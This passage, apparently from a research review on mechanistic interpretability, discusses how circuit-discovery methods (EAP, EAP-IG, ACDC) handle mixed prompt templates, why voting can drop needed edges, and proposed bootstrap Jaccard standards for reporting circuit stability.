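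*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) uses a related method that removes edges whose scores change sign between samples, since these are probably noisy. For IOI in GPT-2, 9.1% of edges changed sign across ten samples. In a mixed dataset, though, an edge's scores can have opposite signs on two templates and nearly cancel when averaged. Small changes in the mixture can then flip the sign of the average, so the filter could remove an edge that matters in both templates.

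### How a vote can remove a needed edge

Suppose a task has five templates and researchers extract one circuit from each. Edge A matters in every template. Edge B carries information needed only in the first four, and edge C does the equivalent job in the fifth. The table shows how much each edge adds to a circuit's faithfulness, assuming the contributions add up.

| Edge | Templates 1 to 4 | Template 5 | Circuits that include it | Unanimous vote | Majority vote |
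|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 of 5 | Keep | Keep |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 4 of 5 | Drop | Keep |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 1 of 5 | Drop | Drop |

Each template's own circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9. The unanimous circuit contains only edge A and scores 0.5 on every template. The majority circuit scores 0.9 on the first four templates and 0.5 on the fifth, for an average of 0.82. That average would meet the common target of 80%, even though faithfulness on the fifth template falls by nearly half. *CIRCUS* would label edge C as noise.

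In the word-frequency study, majority circuits recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Every word frequency seemed to require the same computation, so the edges that failed to recur were mostly substitutes for one another. In this example, however, nothing in the majority circuit can replace edge C. Only a test on the fifth template can distinguish the two cases, because the edges recur equally often in both.

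The threshold also matters a lot in real models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds a task's circuit from the components that recur across single prompts. When a component had to appear in at least 85% of the prompts' circuits, the shared set covered an average of 61% of each prompt's circuit. When it had to appear in all of them, coverage fell to 39%. For circuits made of single neurons, coverage was effectively zero at both thresholds.

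### A proposed standard for stability

Méloux and colleagues would keep the ordinary circuit but require researchers to report how stable it is. They recommend resampling the prompts with replacement, repeating the search, and reporting both the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and the standard deviation of the circuit error divided by its mean. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, try others, and vary the strength of the corruption. If a mechanism appears only under particular settings, researchers should report that.

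They tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples to be called stable, but stress that the field still needs to discuss where to set the threshold. Their own circuits average 0.561, well below 0.8.

A fixed threshold is also much stricter for small circuits. Two circuits of 400 edges can each contain 44 edges that the other lacks and still have an index of 0.80, but two circuits of seven edges that each contain one edge the other lacks have an index of 6/8, or 0.75. Reporting circuit sizes next to the index, or giving more weight to edges with high scores, would make this visible. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted index might reveal a stable core in circuits whose weaker edges keep changing.

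### A stable circuit can still be a mixture

A circuit that combines two mechanisms could still pass the bar, because bootstrap resampling barely changes the proportions of a mixed dataset. With 600 prompts, half from each of two tasks, a resample usually contains between 276 and 324 prompts from the first task. An edge that scores 0.9 on that task and 0 on the other then averages between 0.41 and 0.49, well above a cut-off of 0.2. The circuits found in different resamples would therefore have a mean Jaccard index close to 1, even though each one combines the two tasks.

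Mixing prompts that use different circuits adds some noise to the average edge scores. Suppose an edge's score has a standard deviation of half its mean on the prompts that use it. If all 600 prompts use the edge, the standard error of its average score is about 2% of that average. If only half of them do, it is about 5%. Edges that score close to the cut-off would therefore move in or out of the circuit more often, but edges well above it would stay in.

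Rai and colleagues did not publish a bootstrap index for their mixed circuits, so this is a prediction. Their results make it plausible, because EAP-IG circuits in Llama stayed nearly as faithful as each task's own circuit over a far wider range of proportions than resampling would produce. A circuit can also look unstable even when all the prompts have the same form. Their circuits from two halves of a single variant's data had an index of only 0.58.

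Researchers have to resample within each template to avoid the first error. They can then compare the overlap within templates with the overlap between them, and report faithfulness for each template instead of one average. For EAP and EAP-IG, the extra resamples take very little compute. A dataset's edge scores are averages of the scores for single prompts, so researchers can save those scores once and average them again for each resample without rerunning the model. The saved scores would take up about 4 gigabytes for 600 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The faithfulness tests still need new model runs, and ACDC has to repeat its whole search for each resample.
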